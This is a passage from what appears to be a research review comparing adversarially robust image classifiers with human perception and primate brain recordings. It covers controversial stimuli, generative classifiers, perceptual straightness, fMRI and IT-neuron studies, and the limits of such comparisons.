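This is good evidence that people and the network can use some of the same features, and it doesn't depend on whether altered images fool people. The learners improved on unaltered images, so the enhancement must have drawn their attention to features that distinguish the classes. In one moth species, it enlarged the dark spot in the middle of each wing, which is a real mark of that species. Testing a group that practised on images enhanced by a standard network would show how much of the gain depends on adversarial training.

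The match with human judgment was far from complete. With strong enhancement, harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This exaggerated a real difference from melanoma, which often has an irregular border, but removed much of the variety among harmless moles. A network can therefore learn what makes an example typical without learning the full range of examples in the class.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

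Reznik and colleagues used controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks classify differently, to test where robust networks put the boundaries between classes. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, such images often looked meaningless to people when both networks were robust, so they could not be used to test whether people and networks distinguish objects in the same way.

To get recognisable objects, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs from random numbers and a class label. Each candidate picture depended on 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled its appearance and two controlled the mixture of the two classes. An evolutionary search adjusted these numbers to minimise

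−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁(A | x) is the probability that the first network gives to class A for image x, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives to class B. The sum is low only if both networks are confident in their different answers. The search needs no gradients, so a network that merely hides its gradients gains no protection.

All four networks, two convolutional and two transformers, had been adversarially trained with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. They form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to each pair from the eight used, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. With three images for each combination of pair and classes, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image. They chose between the two networks' answers, with no time limit, and reported how certain they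 were.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A person and one of the four networks, on images made to divide that network from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| A person and one of the four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| A person and one of 17 further robust networks, all images | 67.3% on average |
| Two of the 17 further networks | 67.2% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |
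| A person and the majority of the other people, on images made to divide one of the four networks from another | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the low scores in the first row. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four networks agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48% to 53% of the time, while the majority answer among the other people matched theirs at least 92.6% of the time. On a measure that also accounted for confidence, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, and the transformers showed no reliable match.

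### How much of the result comes from the design

For each image in the experiment, two networks give different answers, and a person has to choose one of them. Each human answer therefore agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so their rates of agreement with people must average 50%. This is why the four scores, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, also average 50%.

The design does not force each network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating human answers from one network's preferences, with enough randomness added that the simulated people agreed with one another as much as real people did. The chosen network then scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on images made to target it. The experiment would therefore have detected it if one of the four networks had judged these images as people do.

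But the four networks could not all have scored highly at once. If one had scored 86%, the other three would have had to average 38%. The even scores therefore show that none of the four is clearly closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how far the group as a whole is from people. Even two networks that each matched people on exactly 99% of all images would split the human answers evenly if the experimenter kept only the images on which they disagreed.

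Two other findings are more informative. People often agreed about what these images show, and whenever they did, at least one of two confident networks was wrong. Such images were easy to find, since eight runs of the search for each combination yielded 991 of the 1,008. The 17 further networks were not used to make the images, so they could have matched people's judgments every time. Their average agreement with people was 67.3%, 14 points below the agreement between two people.

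Those 17 networks agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. A rough calculation suggests that each matched the majority human answer on about 72% of images. If their errors were independent, two of them would agree about 60% of the time. They actually agreed 67.2% of the time, so either they share some errors or some images are hard for all of them, but many errors are still specific to one network. Robust networks do not seem to share a common alternative to human categories.

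The 14-point gap comes from images chosen because they confused robust networks, and would be smaller on ordinary photographs. The experiment also included no standard networks, so it cannot show that adversarial training failed to help. In the earlier work on digits and small photographs, when a robust network and a standard one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training can bring a network's judgments closer to people's and still leave a large gap between them.

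Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people. This is weak evidence that robustness and agreement are unrelated. All the networks were already fairly robust, and a true correlation of almost 0.5 could easily go undetected in so small a sample. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a large and varied set of vision models on many measures of similarity to people. On average, similarity correlated only weakly with robustness, but a few measures predicted it strongly, so the answer depends partly on which kind of similarity is measured.

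### How both results can be true

Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limited reach of adversarial training, which requires a network to give the same answer for all images within a small distance of each training photograph. A perturbation budget of 4/255 covers at most about a twentieth of the typical distance between two photographs. In the large space between photographs, the training objective does not determine where the boundaries between classes should lie.

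This explains how robust networks can disagree with people about images that are far from any photograph, but not why they sometimes agree about such images. Gaziv and colleagues used perturbations ten times larger than those their network had been trained to resist, and these still shifted people's judgments in the intended direction. Both results would make sense if people and networks use some, but not all, of the same features.

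Suppose a person tells cats from dogs by the ears, x₁, and the muzzle, x₂, where positive values are cat-like, and answers "cat" if x₁ + x₂ is above zero. A robust network relies mostly on the ears and outputs "cat" if x₁ + 0.2x₂ is above zero. Both classify an animal with x₁ = x₂ = −1 as a dog. An attacker who follows the network's gradient adds t to x₁ and 0.2t to x₂. The network's score becomes −1.2 + 1.04t and changes sign when t is about 1.15. The person's score becomes −2 + 1.2t and changes sign when t is about 1.67. The same kind of perturbation can therefore change both answers, but it must be about 1.4 times as large to change the person's.

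An animal with a dog's ears (−1) and a very cat-like muzzle (2) scores 1 for the person and −0.6 for the network, so the person sees a cat and the network classifies it as a dog. An attack on the network changes the image in a way that also moves the person's score somewhat in the same direction, so this test tends to make the two look similar. A search for disagreement looks for images on which their different weights lead to different answers, so it tends to make them look different.

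Evidence such as the more recognisable metamers of robust networks also points to a partial match. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for very different images that produce the same response in a robust network, and found that people recognised them best when the search maximised the difference in pixels rather than in the network's later stages. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use robust networks to guide changes to images that shift activity in the visual cortex of macaques.

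The two main studies also used different networks. Reznik and colleagues used four networks with maximum-norm training, which Gaziv and colleagues had found less effective than Euclidean training for steering people's judgments. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the kind of robustness rather than robustness in general.

### Learning what images look like

If adversarial training leaves most of image space unconstrained, a training objective that covers more of it might bring a network's judgements closer to people's. A discriminative model learns only which class to assign to an image, whereas a generative model learns how likely different images are, so it has to learn something about what objects look like as a whole. In Golan and colleagues' tests on small photographs, the model that best predicted people's judgements combined the two approaches.

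Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the mixture while keeping the network's design and training images the same. They used joint energy-based models, which rely on a spare degree of freedom in an ordinary classifier. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is free to represent how likely the image is. Training can then improve both terms of

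log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x),

where the first term on the right is ordinary classification and the second is the likelihood of the image. The researchers gave the second term a weight of α and the first a weight of 1 − α, and trained models at 11 values of α from 0 to 1.

In each of six tests comparing the models with people, a mixture matched people best. The best α was about 0.3 for the parts of a picture that people find informative, around 0.5 or 0.6 for most of the other tests, and 0.8 for how human answers spread over ambiguous images. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the best mixtures followed shape nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 96% for people.

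The pattern across all six tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the best of the 11 values were random on each test, it would fall between the two extremes on all six about 30% of the time. A purely generative model here also learns nothing about class labels, so it was bound to do badly on tests that require naming an object. Comparing a pure classifier with one that had some generative training is more informative. In that comparison, the added training brought the models closer to people on several very different tests.

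None of the six tests used adversarial perturbations or controversial stimuli, so they do not show that mixed models draw class boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues say nobody has tested whether generative classifiers have more human-like boundaries on images as varied as ImageNet's.

### How a network follows a moving scene

Tests with still images leave out how people see changing scenes. In 2019 Hénaff and co-workers found that human perception "straightens" natural videos. The pixel values of successive frames trace a very crooked path through the space of images, but the path through people's internal representation, estimated from their judgements, is straighter. A straighter path may make it easier to predict what comes next.

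Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, measured the same property in networks. Let xₜ be the activity of a network layer for frame t, and vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁ the change since the previous frame. The curvature at that point is the angle between successive changes,

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) ),

and the average over the video measures how crooked the path is. If the activity always changes in the same direction, the angle is 0°. If each change is perpendicular to the last, it is 90°.

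Standard classifiers generally made the path traced by a video's frames more crooked than it was in the pixels. Most adversarially trained classifiers made it straighter, and all of them produced a straighter path than their standard counterparts did. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more were also more accurate under attack. Robust networks' class probabilities varied less over the course of a video.

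This effect depends on both the training method and the task. Harrington and colleagues found no comparable straightening in models designed to cope with blur, noise and similar damage, or in a network whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex, although that stage makes the network harder to attack. Adversarial training had little effect on the curvature of networks that label every pixel of a scene, whose output has to change as objects move.

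Straightness is one more property that robust classifiers share with human vision, but it is weak evidence that they sort images into the same categories as people. A network could represent a video of a walking dog as a perfectly straight path and still label every frame a cat. Measuring curvature takes little effort and no new human participants, so it is useful for rejecting models that are clearly unlike people, but it cannot replace a test of what people see.

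### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful missing experiment would compare networks with the same design and training images, but trained in three ways: without adversarial perturbations, with Euclidean ones, or with maximum-norm ones. Other networks would supply the controversial images, so that all the networks being compared could agree with people. If the robust networks matched people's judgments no better than the standard ones, adversarial training would have little effect on category boundaries. If only the Euclidean networks did better, the kind of perturbation used in training would explain part of the difference between the two main studies.

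A second experiment could measure how agreement between people and networks changes with distance from the original photograph. An image generator that uses none of the networks under test would gradually turn a photograph of a dog into a picture of a cat. People and networks would classify the image at every step, and people could also answer "both" or "neither". If Reznik and colleagues are right, agreement should be high near the photograph and fall beyond the training budget, and networks trained with a larger budget should agree with people further into the series.

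If agreement between people and networks instead depended on the kind of change rather than its size, the features would matter more than the perturbation budget. Researchers could then change the ears, muzzle and fur separately and estimate how much each feature affects people's judgments and each network's classifications. A network that weighted the features as people do should also agree with people on new controversial images, including those made to target that network.

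## What brain recordings show about adversarial perturbations

Experiments that record only people's answers may miss effects of a perturbation on the brain. Someone may still recognize the dog in a perturbed photograph because the perturbation had no effect on the brain's visual areas, or because it changed their activity too little to alter the decision. Recordings of brain activity can distinguish these cases. Most of the relevant recordings come from the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. It runs from early visual cortex, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges, to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where many neurons respond to complex shapes or to kinds of object such as faces.

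### Brain imaging in people

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply. The participants saw 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions: unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from each of two white-box attacks that made a network classify every picture as a gibbon. They pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.2% for all four versions, with no reliable difference between them.

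Brain activity and network activity have different units, so the researchers compared them indirectly. For each brain area and each version of the pictures, they calculated how much the activity patterns differed between each pair of pictures, which gave a 48-by-48 table. They made similar tables for the network's layers and correlated the tables.

The attacks mainly disrupted the network's last three layers, while random noise had a weaker effect across all layers. People's tables for attacked pictures resembled the network's tables for unaltered pictures, but their tables for unaltered and noisy pictures did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial patterns differently from random noise, and that a later stage corrects for them.

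The data are too noisy to support much of this. People's tables for unaltered pictures correlated slightly negatively with their tables for altered ones, although both sets showed the same objects. Oddly, the brain resembled the network only for attacked pictures. Each participant saw each version of a picture only twice, and each version had its own scanning runs, so differences between runs could look like effects of the perturbation. The button task was also insensitive, because half the pictures showed faces, and a face altered to look more like a gibbon is still animate.

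In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, including one author of the study. They showed them 40 photographs, a perturbed copy of each that AlexNet misclassified, and 40 fooling images that AlexNet assigned to the same classes as the photographs with over 99% confidence. They recorded from four early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects.

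In all five brain areas of all three people, the table for the original photographs was closer to the table for the perturbed copies than to the table for the fooling images. Only four of the 15 comparisons between fooling images and photographs showed any reliable resemblance. This pattern matches what people see. In AlexNet's first seven layers, the fooling images were never closer to the photographs than the perturbed copies were. The order reversed only in the last layer, which gives the class, where AlexNet grouped the fooling images with the photographs.

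Zhang and colleagues also used AlexNet's activity to predict brain activity. They fitted 120 linear models to the responses to ordinary photographs, one for each combination of person, brain area and layer. Of these, 113 also predicted responses to the perturbed photographs better than chance, but only nine did so for the fooling images.

These results confirm that people's visual areas respond differently to fooling images and photographs. They provide little evidence about sensitivity to small perturbations, because a perturbed photograph shares almost all its pixel values with the original, and early visual areas would respond similarly to both regardless of what the person perceived. It would be better to compare the perturbation with random noise of equal size.

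The mismatch inside AlexNet can arise because the tables reflect every difference between activity patterns, while a class score depends on a single direction in the last hidden layer's activity. An attack can move the activity far enough in that direction to change the class while hardly affecting the table. This kind of analysis could miss a small but important change in a brain area in the same way, especially as each fMRI measurement averages over a very large number of neurons.

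### Face neurons in monkeys

Electrodes in a monkey's brain record from one neuron or a few neighbouring ones, so they can detect much more specific effects. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from two monkeys, in areas of IT cortex that respond strongly to faces. They tried to alter pictures of human faces so that the neurons responded as they normally do to monkey faces. A simple classifier trained on the neurons' responses could tell unaltered human and monkey faces apart with about 98% accuracy. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if this classifier labelled the altered human face a monkey.

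The researchers compared several ways of altering the faces. One blended each face with the most similar monkey face. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another. They also fitted a network to the responses of 22 face neurons and attacked that model, and in a separate method they attacked 14 ordinary networks together. The largest change allowed was a mean squared error of 800, which is a Euclidean length of about 43 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The typical distance between a human face and a monkey face was about 120.

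At this budget, CycleGAN's changes succeeded on 21% of faces, the best attack on the model of the neurons on 19%, and simple blending on 10%. When the researchers turned CycleGAN's changes upside down before adding them, they still succeeded on 16% of faces. Much of CycleGAN's effect may therefore not have depended on how the changes lined up with the face. For the other methods, upside-down changes succeeded on at most about 4% of faces. The perturbations made for ordinary networks had essentially no effect on the neurons.

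People also classified the altered faces, with at least a second to look at each one. The best attack on the model of the neurons made them answer "monkey" for 64% of the human faces. The neural classifier was harder to mislead than people were, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons had a hidden sensitivity to these changes. However, the recordings covered only a small sample of neurons, and the monkeys saw each image for only a tenth of a second.

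To mislead people half the time, the best method needed a squared error of about 750 for human faces and 550 for monkey faces. The corresponding thresholds for the networks were 2.1 and 4.3. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a difference of more than 100 times, which is a ratio of squared errors. In Euclidean length, people tolerated changes about 19 and 11 times as large as the networks did. These ratios probably still overstate the difference, because the researchers could compute the best attack on a network but had to approximate one for people.

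### Single sites that respond to invisible changes

Much smaller changes to an image can affect neurons if the attacker has a good enough model of those neurons. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's IT cortex. They began with a robust version of ResNet-50 and added a layer to predict each site's response. Each day, they used the model to compute perturbations for new photographs, showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs, and retrained the model on the responses. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew by a factor of 2.7.

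They measured each site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ,

where r is the response to an image x and σ is how much the response normally varies between photographs. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neural sites with the units of a network. Neural responses also vary at random, which would make the absolute difference too large on average. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise.

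The sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50. Surprisingly, they were slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two robust networks. The sites may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers had exact gradients for the networks but only an approximate model of the brain.

Even perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1, smaller than changing one pixel from black to white (1.73), had an effect. When 50 people judged whether pairs of images were identical, they detected perturbations of this length with only 51% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. At an average length of about 4, a perturbation could make a photograph from the category that normally excited a recording site least produce as strong a response as one from the category that excited it most. At a length of 10, such altered photographs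 produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the site's best category, though they usually didn't look like that category.

This is the clearest evidence that neurons can respond to changes people do not notice, although it comes from a single monkey. It does not show that the monkey's recognition changed. The researchers aimed each perturbation at one site, and a decision that depends on many sites could be almost unaffected. For example, if a decision averaged 100 sites and a perturbation moved only one of them, by three times its normal spread, the average would move by 0.03 times that spread. Guo and colleagues propose two explanations for the contrast between sensitive neurons and apparently stable perception. Primate recognition may be less robust than people think, or the errors may be corrected, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later area.

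### Steering several sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv and colleagues extended the method from single sites to small populations. They ran six experiments in three monkeys, usually with about ten IT sites each. On the first day they recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses. Overnight they computed perturbations for new photographs, and the next day they tested the original and perturbed versions.

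The goal was to move the population's activity in a chosen direction and no other, for example by raising the response of one site while the rest stayed the same. Let Δ be the change in activity across n sites and u the chosen direction, a vector of length one. The intended effect and the side effect are

Δ · u and ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1).

Both are measured in units of a site's normal spread across photographs, and about four units cover nearly the site's whole range. The attack's budget limited the predicted side effect to between 0.1 and 0.5 units, instead of limiting the change in the pixels.

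Across four experiments with ten sites each, the perturbations typically moved the population 2.7 units towards the target, more than half of a site's normal range. This was about two and a half times the side effect, but the formula for the side effect divides the unintended movement by √9, or 3, because it spreads over nine other directions. Without this division, the unintended movement was about 3.2 units, slightly more than the intended movement. The unintended movement varied from image to image, so averaging over several images reduced it.

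The effect was just as strong in a test that imitated natural viewing by showing eight views of a scene in quick succession. The fitted model generally predicted larger effects than the experimenters measured, so even a robust network differs from IT cortex in ways that affect attempts to control its activity. Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible and suggest that many states of IT cortex may correspond to a similar percept, but they did not test what people or monkeys saw. They also recorded from a tiny fraction of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT cortex, so the other neurons might have carried enough information to keep perception stable.

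### Whether robust networks are better models of the brain

Robust networks' success in steering neurons suggests that they model the ventral stream better than standard networks do. Ordinary prediction scores do not show this difference. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing fMRI recordings of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to the recordings from areas that respond to faces, bodies or places. The fitted networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

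Perturbations with a length of 5, which people in a pilot test could not detect, greatly changed the standard networks' predictions of brain responses but changed the robust networks' predictions much less. Perturbations made for one standard network rarely affected another, while those made for robust networks transferred better. Larger perturbations made with a robust network to raise the face area's predicted response made pictures look more face-like, and those made to lower it removed face-like features. With standard networks, the changes needed for the same predicted effect were so small that the pictures showed nothing meaningful.

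McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that a good brain model should not change its prediction when people cannot see a change in the image. The recordings of Guo and colleagues weaken this argument, because IT sites responded to changes that people could not see. A brain model should therefore be sensitive to the same patterns as the brain, and to the same degree. An fMRI measurement averages many neurons and may change less than a single site does, but McNeal and Ratan Murty's study included no new recordings that could establish how much it should change. The interpretable pictures are predictions about the brain that the researchers plan to test.

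One project made new recordings from macaque IT cortex. Prince (2025), in *Parametric control along encoding axes IT*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust version that predicted the neurons' responses to photographs about equally well. According to *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, the researchers used each network to make a series of images that should raise a recording site's response in steps, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The neurons followed the predicted steps reliably for the robust network's images and far less reliably for the standard network's. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince and co-workers as showing that robust networks give stronger control over neurons.

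A possible explanation, from the abstract of a conference talk, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), is that networks with equal prediction scores can rely on different features, some of them spurious, and that adversarial training seems to favour shape-based features, which match the neurons better.

### A test of shared decisions

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) found no advantage for robust networks in a different test, described in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. They used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they identified the direction in each monkey's neural activity that best separated the two. An image's position along this direction, called its decision variable, measures how car-like or plane-like the monkey's neural response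 to the image was. They did the same for the last hidden layer of each network.

They then correlated the decision variables of two monkeys, two networks, or a monkey and a network across the images within a category. Two systems that separate cars from planes perfectly can still have a low correlation if they rank the cars differently by how plane-like they are. To correct for noise, the researchers split each set of neurons or units in half and divided the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system. For example, a raw correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.5 if the halves correlate at 0.6.

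| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| A monkey and a standard network (43 networks) | 0.29 |
| A monkey and a robust network (9 networks) | 0.27 |
| A monkey and a network trained on larger image collections (13 networks) | 0.24 |
| Two robust networks | 0.69 |

Adversarial training thus made networks more like one another without making them more like the monkeys. Reznik and colleagues, by contrast, found that robust networks agreed with one another on controversial images no more than they agreed with people. The two results are compatible, because controversial images are designed to make networks disagree. Among the standard networks, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well (correlation of −0.70).

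The 0.57 figure comes from a single pair of monkeys, so it is a rough guide to how well a perfect model would do. The monkeys also viewed the images passively and made no choices, so the researchers inferred decisions from neural activity. Still, the average gap of about 0.3 between the monkeys and the nine robust networks is large, and the networks varied little.

### Why the tests rank networks differently

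Prediction, control and shared decisions measure different things. Suppose a neural site responds to curved contours, and nearly all the curved objects in a set of photographs are also furry. A network that encodes only fur will predict the site's response to these photographs well. But using the network to make an image furrier will not increase the site's response, because the contours stay the same. A control test can therefore reveal that the network relies on the wrong feature, because it changes fur without changing curves.

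A network that encodes curves correctly will pass both tests, but it can still fail the test of shared decisions. Suppose it also encodes a second feature, independent of curves, that the neurons don't encode. If both features vary equally within each category, but the second separates the categories three times as well, the best direction for distinguishing the categories gives curves a weight of 1 and the second feature a weight of 3. Within a category, the correlation between the network's decision variable and the neurons' is then only 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32.

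In the first two tests, researchers fit the network to the neurons, and the fit can ignore any network feature that the neurons do not use. The test of shared decisions includes everything in the network that separates the categories. Robust networks could therefore share more features with the neurons than standard networks do and still sort objects differently from monkeys. This fits the behavioural evidence that robust networks partly match people.

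The choice of networks may also matter. Guo et al. and Gaziv et al. used versions of ResNet-50 trained against Euclidean perturbations, while Qian et al. took robust networks from RobustBench, which ranks ImageNet networks by their resistance to maximum-norm attacks. Nobody has yet applied all three tests to the same networks and neurons.

### Training networks to match the brain

Researchers have also made networks more brain-like and then measured their robustness. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trained each network to classify images while matching the activity of one area of the human ventral stream. Networks matched to later areas were more robust to several kinds of attack than those matched to earlier areas. Matching random signals, or the brain's responses to the wrong images, did not give the same benefit, so the gain seems to depend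 on information in the brain activity.

Guiding networks with brain activity may make them more robust by reducing their reliance on fine detail. Any image is a sum of light and dark waves, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of its cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout, while high frequencies carry fine texture. Earlier work found that human object recognition depends mainly on a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliance on this band or on the lowest frequencies could explain the robustness of brain-guided networks.

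They first measured which frequencies the successful attacks on each network used, since an attack concentrates on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. Attacks on the more robust networks used more of the middle band (rank correlation 0.98) and more of the frequencies below 3.5 cycles (correlation 0.87). This evidence alone would suggest that the middle band is the explanation.

The researchers then trained new networks without brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure outside a chosen frequency band, so that only that band carried useful information. Networks that learned to rely on the middle band became easier to attack, and adding the lowest frequencies did not help. Networks that relied on low frequencies alone became slightly more robust at best, although their reliance had shifted much further than that of the brain-guided networks.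 Most of the new networks were no closer to human brain activity than ordinary ones.

Spatial frequency is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Training on scrambled images, which are unnatural, may itself have done some harm, but this would not explain why such large shifts towards low frequencies helped so little. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that brain-guided networks keep images of the same category closer together and easier to separate from those of other categories, and that the change in frequency is a by-product.

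The gain from brain guidance is consistent with the low scores of robust networks in the test of shared decisions, because learning to represent images as the brain does may be only one of many ways a network could become robust.

### From neurons to decisions

The main unanswered question is what happens between the response of IT neurons to a small perturbation and the decision, which seems unaffected by it. Both explanations that Guo and colleagues proposed remain possible because neural recording studies have mostly used passive viewing.

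A decisive experiment would record from several hundred IT sites while a monkey chose between two categories. The researchers would use part of the recordings to find the direction in neural activity that best predicted the animal's choices. They would then compute three kinds of image perturbation with Euclidean lengths from 1 to 30: some aimed at a single site, some aimed at the whole population's decision direction, and some random. If even the perturbations aimed at the decision direction failed to shift activity along it, the population would be more robust than its individual sites. If they shifted activity as far as a real change of object does but the monkey's choices stayed the same, a later area must be correcting the error or using other information. If the choices changed too, primate recognition would be vulnerable to perturbations that current tests on people have missed.

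Response timing would provide further evidence. If a perturbation affected the first spikes but not those a tenth of a second later, that would suggest that feedback within the visual system had corrected the effect.

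## Limits of adversarial examples as a way to compare models with people

Attackers use a network's own weights to compute perturbations that fool it, while people in experiments see only perturbations made for other systems. Experiments may therefore make people look more robust than they are. Recordings from monkeys have shown that neurons can respond to changes that people cannot see, but researchers found those changes only by fitting a model to the neurons and attacking that model, which nobody can do for a whole person.

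### Unequal access

Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that people may have adversarial examples that nobody has found. The weaknesses might differ from person to person, so that an image exploiting those of one brain would not fool anyone else.

Most experiments show the same images to many people and average the answers, so they would miss weaknesses that differ from person to person. The same method could miss weaknesses in networks. Nakkiran's perturbations almost never fooled a newly trained network, so showing them to a hundred new networks would have almost no effect, although an attacker with access to any one of those networks could fool it nearly every time.

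Trial and error would not be a practical way to find a person's weaknesses across a whole photograph either. Detecting a bias of two percentage points in one person takes about 2,400 judgements. At that rate, testing each of the 150,528 values in a photograph would take about 361 million judgements, or more than 11 years at one per second. Changing a single value would probably have an effect far smaller than two percentage points. The search by Kamao and colleagues was practical only because it was limited to 18 directions.

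In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) responds to the defence that visual illusions fool people too. He argues that illusions take great skill to make, whereas a single step along the gradient is enough to fool a network on many images. But that step is easy because the attacker has the network's gradient, so the difference in effort is partly due to the lack of similar access to human vision.

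A fairer comparison tests networks whose gradients the attacker could not access, as is the case with people. In the brief-display experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, most of the perturbed photographs misled two such networks, while people's error rates were only a few percentage points higher than in the control, where the perturbations were turned upside down. The gap between networks and people is therefore large even without this access.

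This control still favours people somewhat. One of the two test networks had the same design as some of the ten attacked networks, and the other was an adversarially trained version of another attacked design. A perturbation should transfer more easily to a similar network than to a human brain. Test networks with very different designs and training data would make the comparison fairer.

Weaknesses specific to one person might also be hard to exploit. Kriegeskorte notes that an attacker would have to hold the image precisely still on the retina. Small crops and rotations undid most of Nakkiran's perturbations, and eye movements might protect people similarly. To test for such weaknesses, an experimenter could fit a network to one person's answers, attack that network, and show the resulting images to that person and to others. Wei and colleagues did something close to this with ambiguous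 digits and found stable individual differences, but those images were already near a boundary between two classes.

### Performance and competence

Test conditions can also hide what a system is able to do. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves when tested. For example, babies' poor motor control hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something.

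Distinguishing between lacking an ability and being unable to show it can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because their vocal tract cannot produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is better evidence that chimpanzees lack an ability than their failure to speak is.

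People are limited by the resolution of their eyes. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. Firestone points out that some perturbations are too small to alter an 8-bit display, so a person who does not react to one was never shown it. Firestone credits the retina-like blur in the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues with producing perturbations that look dog-like to people as well as to networks. However, the experiment also attacked ten networks at once and allowed pixel changes of 32 levels, so it cannot show how much the blur contributed.

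Limited intensity resolution is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Gaziv and colleagues' tests, the standard network's perturbations did not shift people's answers toward the target category, even when the changes were far larger than the smallest step a screen can show. The patterns might still have been too fine for the eye to see. Enlarging the images would test this, because it would make the patterns coarser without changing any pixel values.

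Viewing time is harder to equalise. Brief, masked displays limit feedback in the brain, and most of the networks have no feedback. Wichmann and Geirhos object that people in the 2018 experiment were right only about 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and that the images extended well into peripheral vision. They regard these conditions as too extreme to test normal recognition. Their objection is fair if the experiment is meant to measure everyday robustness, but a difficult task is sensible for detecting a weak response that people and networks share.

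Feedback also poses a problem for Firestone's distinction. A mask removes an unfair advantage if feedback only aids human recognition, but if feedback is part of how people recognise objects, the mask removes some of the competence that the experiment is meant to measure. An experimenter therefore needs a theory of vision to decide which constraints are superficial.

Networks are also constrained, above all by having to choose from a fixed list of answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* showed that agreement between people and networks on fooling images depends heavily on which wrong answers are available. Firestone suggests also asking people for several answers in order of preference. For example, many networks classify one picture that combines a teapot with a golf ball as "golf ball", while people call it a teapot, but "golf ball" might well be people's second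 choice. Similarly, two visitors to Michelangelo's *David* might see the statue the same way even if one says "man" and the other says "marble".

These adjustments narrow some differences, but perturbations designed to fool standard networks still rarely mislead people under clear viewing conditions. The most serious reason to doubt that people are as robust as they appear is that attackers can use a network's internals to design perturbations but have no comparable access to the human visual system.

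### What would count as an adversarial example for a person

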